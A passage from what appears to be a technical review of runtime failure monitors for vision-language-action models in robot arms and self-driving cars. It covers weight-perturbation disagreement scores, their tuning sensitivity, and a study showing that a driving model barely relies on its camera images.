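where n is the number of inputs to the matrix, σ sets the strength of the change, and A and B are narrow matrices of random numbers. Narrow matrices take far less memory than a full set of changes. The original model controls the robot, four changed versions plan from the same image, and the score is the variance of the five plans. All five start from the same noise, so random sampling doesn't contribute to the score.

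The method had an average AUC-ROC of 0.866 in 6,000 simulated attempts with moved, recoloured or otherwise changed objects and scenes, compared with 0.814 for running the unchanged model five times with different noise. With a single changed version, which takes the same number of runs as one metamorphic relation, the method scored 0.852. On a real robot arm that had learned to pick up a green cup and was given a black one, it scored 0.862, while a detector of unfamiliar inputs scored 0.948.

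The method needs careful tuning. On the real arm, the AUC-ROC was 0.75 at the best strength and 0.40 at three times that strength. Lee and Har chose the strength using recordings that included failures, and such recordings might not exist for a new car. They tested only robot arms and did not compare the method with image changes. It also can't replace the mirror relation, since changing the weights does not test whether a model treats left and right alike.

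Comparing successive plans, as the robot monitor Sentinel does, takes less computation. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) combined a version of this check with a test for unusual activity inside the model, which together added only 1–2% to the running time. They warn that it can miss consistent failures, such as a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction.

### Models that barely use the camera

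A model that ignores the camera would satisfy every invariance relation, as the toy network that always outputs 0 does. In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that Impromptu-VLA comes close to ignoring the camera on recorded drives. The model receives one camera image and a text description of the car's motion over the last three seconds. Removing the image raised its average error by only 7%, from 0.311 to 0.333 metres. On most recorded drives, the car's recent motion is apparently enough to predict its path over the next three seconds.

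The image mattered more in a simulator where the model's plans controlled the car. Removing it lowered the safety score by 15%. In one scene with a stationary vehicle ahead, the model slowed down with the image and drove on without it. A monitor is most needed in cases like this, and low disagreement scores on ordinary roads would not reveal them.

However, the simulator scores are hard to interpret. The car crashed in 77% of scenarios even with a clear image. Reducing the image's resolution by 90% lowered the score by 32%, more than removing the image did, and shuffling large blocks of the image raised it by 8%. The study by He and colleagues tested only one model, and the blank-camera results from Manalu and colleagues show that Alpamayo's paths depend much more on its images.

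Relations that require the path to change can expose a model that doesn't use its camera images, as moving the apple does for a robot arm. On the road, the monitor would have to add or move an object convincingly in every camera view, so blanking the images is much easier. If this hardly changes the path, agreement between the paths predicted from a frame and its blurred copy is not evidence that the model has interpreted the road correctly. A blank image may rightly produce the same path on an empty, straight road, so the monitor should discount the agreement rather than raise an alarm.
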